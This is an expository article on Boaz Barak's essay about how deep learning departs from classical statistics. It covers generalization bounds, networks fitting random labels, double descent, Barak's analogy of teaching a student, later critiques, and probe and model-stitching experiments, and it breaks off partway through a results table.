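# Boaz Barak's essay "The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics"

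## Classical learning theory and where deep networks depart from it

*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* is an essay by Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard University, published on the blog Windows on Theory on 20 June 2022. Barak argues that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, shares its mathematics and code with the fitting of statistical models, but that the training process looks more like teaching a student a skill. In his view, describing it in statistical terms therefore obscures much of what makes deep networks succeed.

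Barak argues that deep learning applies old statistical terms to "a radically different process". He is responding to the common, long-standing remark that machine learning is "simply statistics" with the terms renamed. In the 1990s, the statistician Rob Tibshirani drew up a tongue-in-cheek glossary matching the terms of the two fields. Barak sees some truth in the joke but thinks the problem is that deep learning reuses terms, not that it renames them. He uses "classical statistics" to mean the subject as textbooks explain it, and notes that many statisticians now study deep learning with methods that go beyond it.

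Before the essay, Barak covered the classical theory in *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019), a blog post he wrote about a year after he started working in the field, and in a seminar on machine learning theory that he taught in early 2021.

### Training loss, population loss and the gap between them

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The learner receives n examples, each with an input x (the pixels of a photograph) and the right answer y. It also has a class F of candidate models, each a rule that turns an input into an answer. For a neural network, F contains every function the network can produce by changing its adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A loss function scores a single prediction, in the simplest case with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

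The training loss of a model is its average loss on the n training examples. Its population loss is its expected loss on a new example from the same source. The generalization gap is the population loss minus the training loss. Researchers can't compute the population loss directly, so they estimate it with the test loss, which is the average loss on examples held back from training.

Empirical risk minimization picks the model in F with the smallest training loss. Practitioners often add a regularization term, a penalty that favors simpler models. Both linear regression and the standard training loop for deep networks fit this description, which is why the "simply statistics" remark has some merit.

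In the seminar, Barak answered the objection that only the population loss matters, not the gap, by saying that the population loss is itself a stand-in for good performance in the world. Several steps separate the training loss from that performance, and each can introduce a discrepancy. The theory tries to bound the discrepancy at one step, between the training loss and the population loss.

### The bias-variance tradeoff

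If F is too small, even its best member fits the truth badly, a shortfall statisticians call bias. Enlarging F reduces bias, but a larger class needs more data to narrow down its members, so the chosen model depends more on which examples are in the training sample, an effect called variance. Total error combines the two, so classical theory predicts that error follows a U-shaped curve as F grows, with the lowest error at an intermediate size.

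Empirical risk minimization makes the variance worse because it favors models whose training loss is low by luck. The training loss of any one model equals its population loss plus a random error of roughly 1/√n. These errors hardly matter when there are few models to choose from, but when there are very many, some poor model will probably fit the training examples very well by chance.

Barak cites a 1992 article in which Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat judged the neural networks of the day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception". They argued that the bias-variance tradeoff limited neural networks as it did any other flexible method, and that engineers would have to build in the important features by hand. Barak writes that they turned out to be completely wrong, and that it is interesting to understand why.

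### The counting bound

The simplest theorem about the generalization gap uses only the number of models in F. For a single model fixed before seeing the data, the training loss is an average of n independent draws, so it rarely strays far from its expected value, the population loss. If the losses are between 0 and 1, a standard Chernoff-type inequality shows that the probability that the population loss exceeds the training loss by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

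A learner, however, picks its model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every member of F at once. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here that sum is |F| · e^(−2nε²), where |F| is the number of models. Setting it equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

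For a big class the term with δ hardly counts, and the bound is about √(ln|F| / 2n).

The bound works well with 1,000 models and 50,000 examples. Even at a failure probability of 1%, the gap is at most about 0.01, or one percentage point. But the bound is useless for a modest neural network with one million parameters of 32 bits each. Those parameters allow 2^32,000,000 settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training images, 2n is 100,000, so the bound is about the square root of 222, or 15. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a gap above 1.

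To bring the bound down to 0.1, the same network would need about 1.1 billion images. With only 50,000 images, the class would have to be small enough for about 1,440 bits to specify any member, which is 45 parameters. The usual advice to keep the number of parameters below the number of examples comes from this arithmetic. Barak wrote in 2019 that the classical theorems give vacuous results for networks with millions of parameters and tens of thousands of examples.

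Theorists have sharper ways to measure a class than counting its functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random coin-flip labels. Both can be finite even when the class is infinite. One could therefore hope that the counting bound was too loose, and that the networks training reaches form a much smaller class than all those the architecture can represent.

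### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that ended that hope. The researchers retrained standard image classifiers with the same settings but with random labels in place of the real ones. They did this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. Random labels have no relationship to the images, so the classifiers had no pattern to learn.

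It did not stall. On CIFAR-10, with regularization switched off, Zhang and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
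| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. A larger Inception network trained on ImageNet with random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels.

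For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, even though the network, training method and images were the same. In his seminar, Barak listed what this gap can depend on: the class of functions, the training algorithm, the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the labels. A bound that uses only the first three must also hold for random labels, so for this network it can't be lower than about 90 points. Bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability all fail for this reason. Uniform stability measures how much an algorithm's output can change when one training example changes, and it doesn't depend on how the labels were generated.

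In *ML Theory with bad drawings*, the opening post of the seminar, Barak called this result his favourite example of "theory without theorems", a simple experiment that ruled out a whole line of attempted proofs.

A milder version of the experiment is in some ways more telling, because there is still something to learn. Suppose we toss a coin for each image in CIFAR-10, keeping the label on heads and redrawing it at random from the ten classes on tails. A redrawn label has a one in ten chance of being right, so each label is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. No classifier can exceed 55% accuracy on fresh data of this kind. Yet training accuracy stays near 100%, as Zhang and colleagues found at every level of label noise they tried. The gap between training and test accuracy is then at least 45 points, and more images will not help as long as the network keeps fitting them exactly.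 A valid bound on the gap cannot distinguish a network near the 55% ceiling from one somewhat below it.

None of this refutes the classical theorems, but the classical explanation of why a method generalizes fails for deep networks. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theorems guarantee a small gap when the class is simple, or when the algorithm gives up some fit in exchange for simplicity, and deep networks meet neither condition.

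Some researchers think that even this concedes too much. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points to an older family of bounds that weight the models unequally. Before seeing the data, assign each model h a prior probability P(h). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for losses between 0 and 1, the gap of every h is at most

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If all models get equal weight, P(h) is 1/|F| and the result is the counting bound again. If models with short descriptions get more weight, the bound depends on how far one can compress the particular network that training found. The limit of roughly 1,440 bits from the example above then applies to the compressed file, and the million parameters no longer enter the calculation. These bounds also depend on the labels, since a network that has memorized noise does not compress well. Wilson cites a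 bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extends the approach to language models, again using code length instead of parameter count.

This answers the charge that no theorem covers deep networks, but the guarantee applies only after training, once a network turns out to be compressible. It doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson calls it an open question why this tendency seems stronger in larger models. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that description length depends on the choice of encoding, so an appeal to simplicity can rest on an unstated and undefended assumption about the world.

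### Double descent

The U-shaped curve also had problems. Barak's example in the seminar was fitting polynomials of increasing degree to n points that lie near the graph of a fairly simple polynomial, each shifted up or down by noise. The fit is poor while the degree is lower than that of the true polynomial. As the degree rises past that, the fitted polynomial increasingly fits the noise. When it has exactly n coefficients, only one such polynomial passes through all n points, and it usually swings wildly between them, so the training loss is zero but the test loss is very high.

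Classical intuition covers only the cases up to this point. With more than n coefficients, many polynomials pass through all the points, and the outcome depends on which one the algorithm picks. Under suitable conditions, if it picks the one whose vector of coefficients has the smallest norm (length), the curve becomes smoother as the degree grows and the test loss falls again.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this pattern double descent and measured it on real data. In one experiment they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a weighted sum of N randomly chosen wave functions, adjusting only the weights. Test error followed the classical U at small N, peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had no predictive ability, and then fell below the bottom of the U. The norm of the weights also peaked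 at N = 10,000. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

Wilson traces double descent back to at least 1989, before it had that name. It also matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, perhaps because ordinary regularization removes it. Barak discusses it only briefly because he does not think over-parameterization is crucial to deep learning's success.

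The cause of double descent is also unsettled. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) reports experiments on image networks of varying width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% or all of the training labels randomized. The peak in test loss largely vanished when predictions were averaged over many settings of the weights, using an ensemble that approximates Bayesian inference. With fully random labels and a width near the peak, the loss was 8.66 for ordinary training and 2.30 for the ensemble, which is the loss from assigning equal probability to each of the ten classes. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from making confident predictions based on a single exact fit. Cheng and Spiegel still say that double descent is not well understood in full generality.

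### Why gradient descent finds the smallest exact fit

The polynomial story relied on an algorithm that picks the exact fit with the smallest norm, although nobody tells it to. For linear models one can prove that gradient descent behaves this way. Gradient descent starts from some setting of the weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. (Deep learning uses a stochastic version, which estimates the direction from a few examples at a time.)

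A linear model that predicts w₁ + 2w₂ for the single data point x = (1, 2) with y = 5 can fit it exactly with infinitely many weights, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient of the squared loss (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can only reach weights of the form t(1, 2). These weights predict 5t, so an exact fit requires t = 1, and gradient descent converges to w = (1, 2). With a step size that halves the remaining distance each time, it passes through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) on the way.

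This is also the solution with the smallest norm. Every exact fit has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1) for some number s. Since (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, the squared norm is 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0. The result depends on the starting point, since the same procedure started from (2, −1) would end at (3, 1), which also fits exactly but has a larger norm.

The argument carries over to many data points. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis's notes to Barak's seminar lecture of February 2021, shows that each update is a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the space those inputs span. The only exact fit in that space is the one with the smallest norm. The lecture also helps explain the peak in double descent. For random data with about as many weights as examples, the equations for the weights are nearly degenerate,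 so a little noise in the labels can make the weights enormous. This instability goes away when there are clearly fewer or more weights than examples.

A small norm does not fully explain generalization. Zhang and colleagues fitted the handwritten digits exactly with a smallest-norm method and got a test error of 1.2%. Standard preprocessing of the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. For deep networks, whose loss is not convex, no equally clean theorem identifies the solution gradient descent will reach.

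### Three gaps

By January 2021, seventeen months before the essay, Barak already had a framework in which statistics was only one part of machine learning. In *ML Theory with bad drawings* he listed the familiar claims that machine learning is "just" statistics, optimization or curve fitting, and answered that practitioners want a system that succeeds in the world, such as a car that drives its passengers safely, quickly and comfortably. Their practice falls short of that goal in three ways.

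The model gap arises because the search covers only a small family of systems. Some restriction is unavoidable because most functions from even a 32-by-32-pixel image to ten classes would take far too many operations for any computer. Approximation theory studies whether the family contains a good system, and "curve fitting" applies to this question.

The algorithm gap arises because the loss surface of a modern network has many low points, and where training ends depends on the starting point and the method. Barak gave an extreme example in 2019. If a network can fit 20n arbitrary labels in a two-class problem, it can be trained on n correctly labelled examples together with 19n examples whose labels are all flipped. It will fit the n correct examples perfectly, which makes it an optimal solution to empirical risk minimization on those n, but it will do worse than a coin toss on new data.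 Its training loss on the n correct examples is as low as a good network's, so only the way it was trained can distinguish the two.

Barak thought the metric gap was perhaps the widest. It arises because practitioners optimize a quantity that at best correlates with success. Part of the gap is the step from a sample to the population, which the counting bound and related bounds address. But practitioners may also apply the system to data from a different source than its training data, and people often cannot define the success they want, let alone write it as a formula. Barak saw no good way to predict when a system that does well on the measured loss would also do well on related tasks. He used the name "Anna Karenina principle" for the case where it does. Even a tight generalization bound does not predict this, because it assumes that future examples come from the same source as past ones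 and that the loss already measures what matters.

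## The argument: fitting a model or teaching a student

### Prediction and explanation

People use models both to predict observations and to explain them. Barak opens *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* with a case where the two uses favored different models. Ptolemy's model of the planets wrongly put the earth at the center, but it had many adjustable parts, called epicycles, and predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Copernicus's first model had fewer adjustable parts and correctly put the planets in orbit around the sun, but it used circular orbits and its predictions were worse. It was still the better starting point for a theory, because Kepler could refine it into elliptical orbits, which Newton then explained with gravity.

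In physics, the most accurate theory is sometimes also the most illuminating. Barak thinks accuracy and insight conflict in many other fields, and gives the example of data on gene activity and a disease. A model that predicts who will fall ill can use thousands of genes, but a biologist choosing genes to study in the lab needs a short list.

The statistician Bradley Efron studied a similar case in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020). The data covered 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. Efron trained several methods on half of the men and tested them on the other half. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, got one of the 51 test cases wrong. The lasso, a form of regression that keeps only the strongest predictors, got 13 wrong, yet on the full data it usefully pointed to 29 genes. A deep network with 780,736 parameters made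 seven or eight errors, so having many parameters did not by itself produce good predictions.

Statisticians had already quarreled over this tension. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided the field into two cultures. Members of the "data modeling" culture assume that a particular random process generated the data, estimate its parameters and check the fit. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modeling culture and argued that their commitment to it had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

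Efron commented in the same issue that the paper looked, even at second glance, like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He thought prediction alone was only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys aim to identify causes. Barak quotes a later piece in which Efron conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about where the field would go, because prediction algorithms had since become prominent. In 2020, however, Efron still held that these algorithms needed substantial further development before scientists could use them routinely.

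Other statisticians have conceded less. Kass (2021) objects in *The Two Cultures* that testing a model on held-out data assumes future cases will be statistically equivalent to past ones. Kass finds this appropriate in many business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones.

Barak places all of machine learning, deep or not, in Breiman's algorithmic culture. Breiman's two cultures disagreed about what models are for, but both fit models to data. Barak makes the stronger claim that deep learning also differs from the other methods in the algorithmic culture.

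### Why the 1992 forecast failed

His test case is the 1992 forecast by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat that neural networks would need hand-built features. Engineers have since moved away from such features. Convolutional networks, which already existed in 1992, have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are even more general.

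Barak thinks Geman and his co-authors went wrong by treating a deep network as a predictive model that differs from others, such as random forests, only in having more adjustable parameters. He borrows the physicist P. W. Anderson's phrase "more is different." Physicists often need a completely different theory when scale changes by several orders of magnitude, and Barak believes the same is true of deep learning, even where the equations and the code look the same.

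By 2022 many statisticians had moved beyond the textbook theory, and Barak compares them to the physicists who had to extend classical physics in the twentieth century. In *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, Mentch and Hooker (2021) write that Breiman's division now feels "far more ephemeral", largely because data modelers have adopted algorithmic methods. Kass likes to describe machine learning as entirely part of both statistics and computer science. If statistics is defined that broadly, much of Barak's contrast disappears.

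### Two ways of learning

Barak illustrates the claimed difference with two scenarios. In one, a statistician observes inputs x and responses y = f₀(x) + e, where f₀ is the true relationship and e is noise. The statistician chooses a model by empirical risk minimization and hopes that its population loss will be small. In the other, a student learns a mathematical skill, such as computing derivatives, from general instructions and exercises. Barak admits that he has no formal definition of the second scenario, and he compares the two on qualitative features.

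The statistician ends up with an estimate of f₀, while the student ends up with a skill. Barak declines to define "skill", which leaves his most important contrast somewhat vague, but he does give a way to recognize it. The internal representations a student builds while doing exercises can help with a related task, even if the answers are of no direct use for it. For example, a student who had learned to differentiate would have a head start on integrals, whereas a table of correct derivatives would not help.

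More data does not always help the statistician, because irrelevant features and mixing data from two sources both make learning harder. Suppose half of the examples follow y = x and half follow y = −x, the inputs are spread evenly around zero, and nothing shows which rule produced which example. With enough data, the best-fitting line is y = 0, which is wrong for both halves. But a student can do algebra problems alongside calculus problems without getting worse at calculus, and may even get better. Part of this contrast comes from how Barak sets up the two cases. A student can usually tell whether an exercise is about algebra or calculus, and a statistician who knew which half each example came from could fit two lines. The claim that practice on one topic improves performance on another is more interesting.

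The statistician also faces diminishing returns. In many settings, reducing the error to ε takes about k/ε² examples, where k depends on the problem. If an error of 10% takes n examples, an error of 5% takes 4n and an error of 2.5% takes 16n. (The counting bound gives the same rate, with k equal to half of ln|F|.) Under this rule, extra resources allow finer and finer distinctions, but Barak would not expect them to produce a new kind of ability. He grants that students also reach diminishing returns, but before that they go through stages in which a concept suddenly "clicks", and some steps become automatic with repetition.

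When a statistician fits a model, the choice of loss function and dataset matters a great deal. In high dimensions, penalizing the absolute size of the coefficients can produce a very different model from penalizing their squares. Students, by contrast, can use different textbooks and face different grading systems and still learn the same material, and Barak believes they also form similar internal representations. Breiman had stressed nearly the opposite about statistical models, that two analysts can fit the same data equally well and come away with different pictures of nature. Researchers can test Barak's claim by comparing networks trained in different ways.

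The last contrast is the weakest. Some exercises are harder than others for nearly every student, whereas in a textbook statistical problem with many dimensions, most points lie at a similar distance from the boundary between classes and so should be about equally hard. But data from a mixture of sources can vary in difficulty too, and Barak partly concedes the point by saying that such variation would not be terribly surprising in the statistical scenario.

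### Which scenario deep learning resembles

Barak accepts that the code belongs to the statistical scenario. To show where he thinks the resemblance ends, he considers an image classifier that engineers train in two stages:

1. A deep network learns a representation r(x), a list of d numbers that encodes the image x, from images without labels. It might learn to fill in a missing part of each image, or to give two altered copies of one photograph closer encodings than two unrelated photographs. This is self-supervised learning.
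2. A linear classifier, or linear probe, learns to predict the label from r(x).

Training the probe is ordinary model fitting, but Barak attributes the "magic" of deep learning to the representation. The first stage uses no labels, so the network can't be estimating the relationship between images and labels. A statistician could answer that it is still estimating something, such as the missing part of the image. But engineers usually want the representation, which they can reuse for tasks they hadn't chosen when training began, rather than the estimate itself.

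Barak sees the other features of the student scenario here too. More data, and more varied data, improves the representation. Larger models have sometimes gained abilities abruptly. Several self-supervised losses work, and as long as engineers make reasonable choices, the amount of data and computation usually matters more than which loss they pick. He adds that people who train large models behave like teachers. While training a large language model, Meta's engineers switched optimization algorithms partway through, according to their log, and even considered changing the activation function, the fixed nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. Barak thinks such a swap makes little sense if training is just fitting a model to data. This is suggestive at best, since statisticians also revise their methods when a fit goes badly.

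Supervised learning, in which the network trains on labelled examples from the start, is an obvious difficulty for this argument. Courses teach it first, and it produced the field's breakthrough on ImageNet. Barak calls its early dominance partly a historical accident, helped by a large labelled dataset, and argues that supervised and self-supervised networks behave similarly "under the hood". If they don't, his argument covers only part of deep learning.

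Barak calls the student picture "hardly perfect either". He compares deep learning to biological evolution, in which many repetitions of one simple rule produce very complex results. Different parts of a network seem to learn different things at different times, including useful representations, fitted predictions and pure noise. He strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists, and that different aspects of the subject call for different points of view.

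### Why Barak sets over-parameterization aside

Most writers who contrast deep learning with classical statistics start with over-parameterized models, which can fit their training data exactly and still do well on new data. Barak doesn't discuss these models until near the end of his essay, and he gives two reasons for waiting.

Barak offers one possible explanation based on the two-stage classifier. If a supervised network is in effect a representation with a simple classifier on top, the labels may have to determine only a small number of parameters. A probe that sorts images into ten classes from a 500-number representation has about 5,000 weights, a tenth of the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The usual advice to have fewer parameters than examples would then hold for the part of the system that learns from labels.

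His other reason is that deep networks are special because of their absolute size, regardless of how many training examples they have. Self-supervised models are typically not over-parameterized, and even very large language models have datasets that are larger still. Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021), in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, likewise describe GPT-3 and T5 as under-parameterized. A theory of why exact fits can be harmless would therefore leave out some of the most important systems, though Barak notes that their performance is no less mysterious.

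Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi tested how much reusing limited data matters in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020). They compared a "real world", where a network sees the same examples many times, with an "ideal world", where every training step uses fresh ones. They then split the real-world test error into the ideal-world test error plus the gap between the two.

The ideal world needs far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Sedghi and Nakkiran trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 to produce about 6 million synthetic images. A standard image network made 100 passes over 50,000 of these images in the real world and a single pass over 5 million in the ideal world. Both networks therefore processed 5 million images in the same number of steps. Their test errors stayed very close until the real-world network's training error fell below 1%. Sedghi and Nakkiran also report this pattern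 for other architectures, including a vision transformer.

Barak takes the two worlds to represent the over-parameterized and under-parameterized regimes, and the result supports his view that the difference between these regimes is not what makes deep learning work. It also changes the question from why networks generalize from limited data to why they learn so quickly from fresh data. Sedghi and Nakkiran find, for example, that pre-training helps mainly by speeding up learning in the ideal world. But the result doesn't favor the student picture, because someone who sees training as fitting a model can study that speed as readily as someone who sees it as teaching a student.

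### How much existing theory can explain

Two later papers make a strong case that existing theory covers much of what people find strange about deep learning. Neither discusses Barak's essay, but both are relevant to it.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the double descent curves that Belkin and colleagues had reported for methods other than neural networks. In the decision tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once the tree could grow no further, they increased the count by averaging more trees. Test error started its second descent exactly where they switched. When Curth and colleagues varied the size of the trees and the number of trees separately, each gave a curve with no second descent.

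A similar switch happens in linear regression once there are more features than examples. With n examples, the exact fit with the smallest norm is then equivalent to compressing the features into n dimensions and fitting n coefficients. Adding features improves those dimensions but doesn't increase the number of fitted coefficients. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, remove it or create several by controlling when the switch happened.

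They then replaced the parameter count with an effective one. Each of these methods predicts the response at a new input as a weighted sum of the training responses. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test inputs. A nearest-neighbor method that averages the k closest examples gives each of them a weight of 1/k, so the squares sum to 1/k and the effective number is n/k. With 10,000 training examples, the effective number is 10,000 for k = 1 and 100 for k = 100. When plotted against this measure, the test error curves for trees, boosting and linear regression are U-shaped again. Curth and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work for deep networks.

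Wilson does include deep networks, and argues that over-parameterization, double descent and harmless exact fits are neither mysterious nor peculiar to them. The unifying idea is a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. One example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty of γʲ·wⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line. If they are pure noise, the higher terms are still available to fit them. Wilson shows a polynomial of degree 150 doing both. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, also reproduces the results of the CIFAR-10 experiments with partly random labels, fitting every training label and still predicting reasonably well.

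Efron had expected something like this in 2001. In his comment on Breiman, he wrote that some successful algorithms had more adjustable parameters than data points, and that unless the bias-variance tradeoff no longer held, there had to be a bias "lurking somewhere inside the theory".

Wilson's account offers a rival explanation of why the 1992 forecast failed. Geman and his co-authors thought a flexible model needed hard-wired restrictions to control its variance. In Wilson's account, a soft preference can also control variance, so the forecast could be wrong without deep learning being a radically different process. Wilson also cites a finding that trained vision transformers can treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks, even though only the convolutional networks have this consistency built in.

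Barak's appeal to sudden progress also looks weaker. "Grokking" has become a technical term for when a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fit its training data. Wilson points to work that reproduces this in linear models, so a sudden improvement does not by itself show that a system has stopped fitting a model and started learning a skill.

Wilson largely agrees with Barak about representations, however, and says that learning them is what mostly sets neural networks apart. Most other methods compute a weighted sum wᵀφ(x), where the features φ are fixed in advance and only the weights w come from the data. A neural network computes wᵀφ(x, v) and learns v as well, so it learns the features themselves. Barak's two-stage classifier has the same form, with the representation r as φ and the probe's weights as w.

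Wilson sees feature learning as learning which inputs count as similar. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to encode them similarly. It can then accurately predict an angle of 60 degrees after training only on angles far from 60. Wilson notes that statisticians also have methods for learning similarity, and that it's not entirely clear why neural networks learn it so efficiently.

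Wilson lists two further features as relatively distinctive. One is mode connectivity, which means that separately trained networks are linked by paths of settings with nearly zero training loss, even though the networks along a path make different predictions. This has no counterpart in Barak's comparison. The other is how widely a single network's abilities apply, which is much closer to what Barak means by a skill. For example, a language model trained only to complete text can forecast numerical time series about as well as models built for that purpose.

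Wilson's explanation is that neural networks and real-world data share a bias toward short descriptions. One can even derive a meaningful bound on the error that a network trained on one problem will make on another, which is a step toward a statistical theory of transfer. But the bound requires labelled examples from the new problem, so an engineer can't use it to predict in advance which new tasks a representation will be good for.

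## The experiments behind the student picture

Barak co-authored several of the experiments that he cites for the student picture. The most important ones test his claims about representations.

### How much a linear probe can memorize

A deep network trained with labels from start to finish can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly even when the labels are random. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, found that two-stage classifiers, which train a linear probe on a self-supervised representation, fit only 15% to 25% of the random labels. These classifiers can still be nearly as accurate on real labels. The paper cites one that scored 79.8% on ImageNet, against 80.5% for the same architecture trained with labels throughout.

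They also studied the generalization gap of these classifiers, measured here as training accuracy minus test accuracy. They compared an ordinary training run with a noisy one, in which they replaced about 5% of the labels at random, and scored every prediction against the original labels. The comparison splits the gap into three parts:

- The robustness gap is the training accuracy lost because of the noise.
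- The rationality gap is the noisy run's accuracy on the mislabelled training images minus the ordinary run's accuracy on new images.
- The memorization gap is the noisy run's accuracy on all training images minus its accuracy on the mislabelled ones.

Suppose the ordinary run scores 90% in training and 84% on new images, while the noisy run scores 89% on all training images and 85% on the mislabelled ones. The three gaps are then 1, 1 and 4 points, and they add up to the generalization gap of 6. A negative gap counts as zero, so in general the sum is an upper bound on the generalization gap. A network that fits every label gets all the mislabelled images wrong and at least 95% of the whole training set right, so its memorization gap is at least 95 points.

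For the two-stage classifier, Bansal and his co-authors proved that the memorization gap is at most

(1/η) · √(C / 2n),

where η is the share of labels replaced, n is the number of examples and C measures the complexity of the probe alone. The size of the deep network does not matter. C is never larger than the length of the probe's description, but that length is too crude to use here. A probe with 5,000 weights of 32 bits takes 160,000 bits, which for 50,000 images and 5% noise gives a bound of about 25, when no gap can exceed 1. They instead estimated C from the statistical dependence between the probe's errors and the changes to the labels. This gave bounds on the whole generalization gap as low as 4% on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on ImageNet.

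The theorem covers only the memorization gap. The other two gaps were small in most of the experiments, but no proof guarantees this. For example, a representation could encode the training images well and turn every new image into a row of zeros. The probe would memorize nothing and still fail on new images, so the rationality gap would be large. Bansal and colleagues argue that sensible methods avoid this, since a wrong label should not help more than no label. They prove that a method with a positive rationality gap can be improved by adding each new image to the training set with a random label and retraining, though this is far too slow to use.

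The result supports Barak's suggestion that the part of the system that learns from labels follows fairly classical rules. It does not explain why the representation is good, because a classifier that does equally badly on old and new images also has a small gap.

### Stitching networks together

Barak extends the argument to supervised networks by claiming that they learn similar representations. Comparing their internal numbers directly is difficult, since two networks can hold the same features in a different order. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used a method that Lenc and Vedaldi had introduced in 2015:

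1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
2. Connect the early layers of B to the later layers of A through one simple new layer. For most image networks, this layer can recombine the features at each position but cannot combine neighboring positions.
3. Train only the new layer. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of A.

Early layers from an untrained network gave a high penalty, so the new layer was not simply learning the task. Joining networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave penalties of up to 3 points. On ImageNet, the early layers of self-supervised networks worked in a supervised network with penalties of up to 5 points, wherever the researchers joined them.

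Less informative labels also did little harm to the early layers. A standard CIFAR-10 network worked about as well when its first half was replaced with that of a network trained only to tell animals from objects, or of one trained with half of its labels randomized. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues, whose experiments all used images, concluded that more data produces a better version of the same representation.

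They called the pattern the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. In the opposite "snowflakes" scenario, every good network has its own incompatible internals. In *ML Theory with bad drawings*, Barak had contrasted the Anna Karenina principle with Goodhart's law, under which a system optimized for one measure does well on that measure and badly on others, like a classifier that fails on slightly altered images. He thought that representations follow the Anna Karenina principle, while decisions sometimes follow Goodhart's law. He limited the principle to "natural" algorithms, measures and architectures, and called the word "natural" a warning sign that researchers do not fully understand when the principle holds.

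Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can pass the stitching test while relying on different information. They trained one network to recognize digits by shape and another to classify images by background color. They then stitched the color network's early layers into the shape network and tested the result on images where color and shape each indicated the correct answer. The combined network scored higher than the shape network alone, whichever layer they joined them at.

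They also trained the connecting layer on tasks the receiving network had never learned. In one case they replaced the early network with random vectors grouped into clusters, one cluster per class:

| Source of the early representation | Receiving network | Accuracy, join before block 1 | Accuracy, join before block 3 | Accuracy, join before final classifier | Receiving network on its own task |
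|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | Birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random vectors | Photographs | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |

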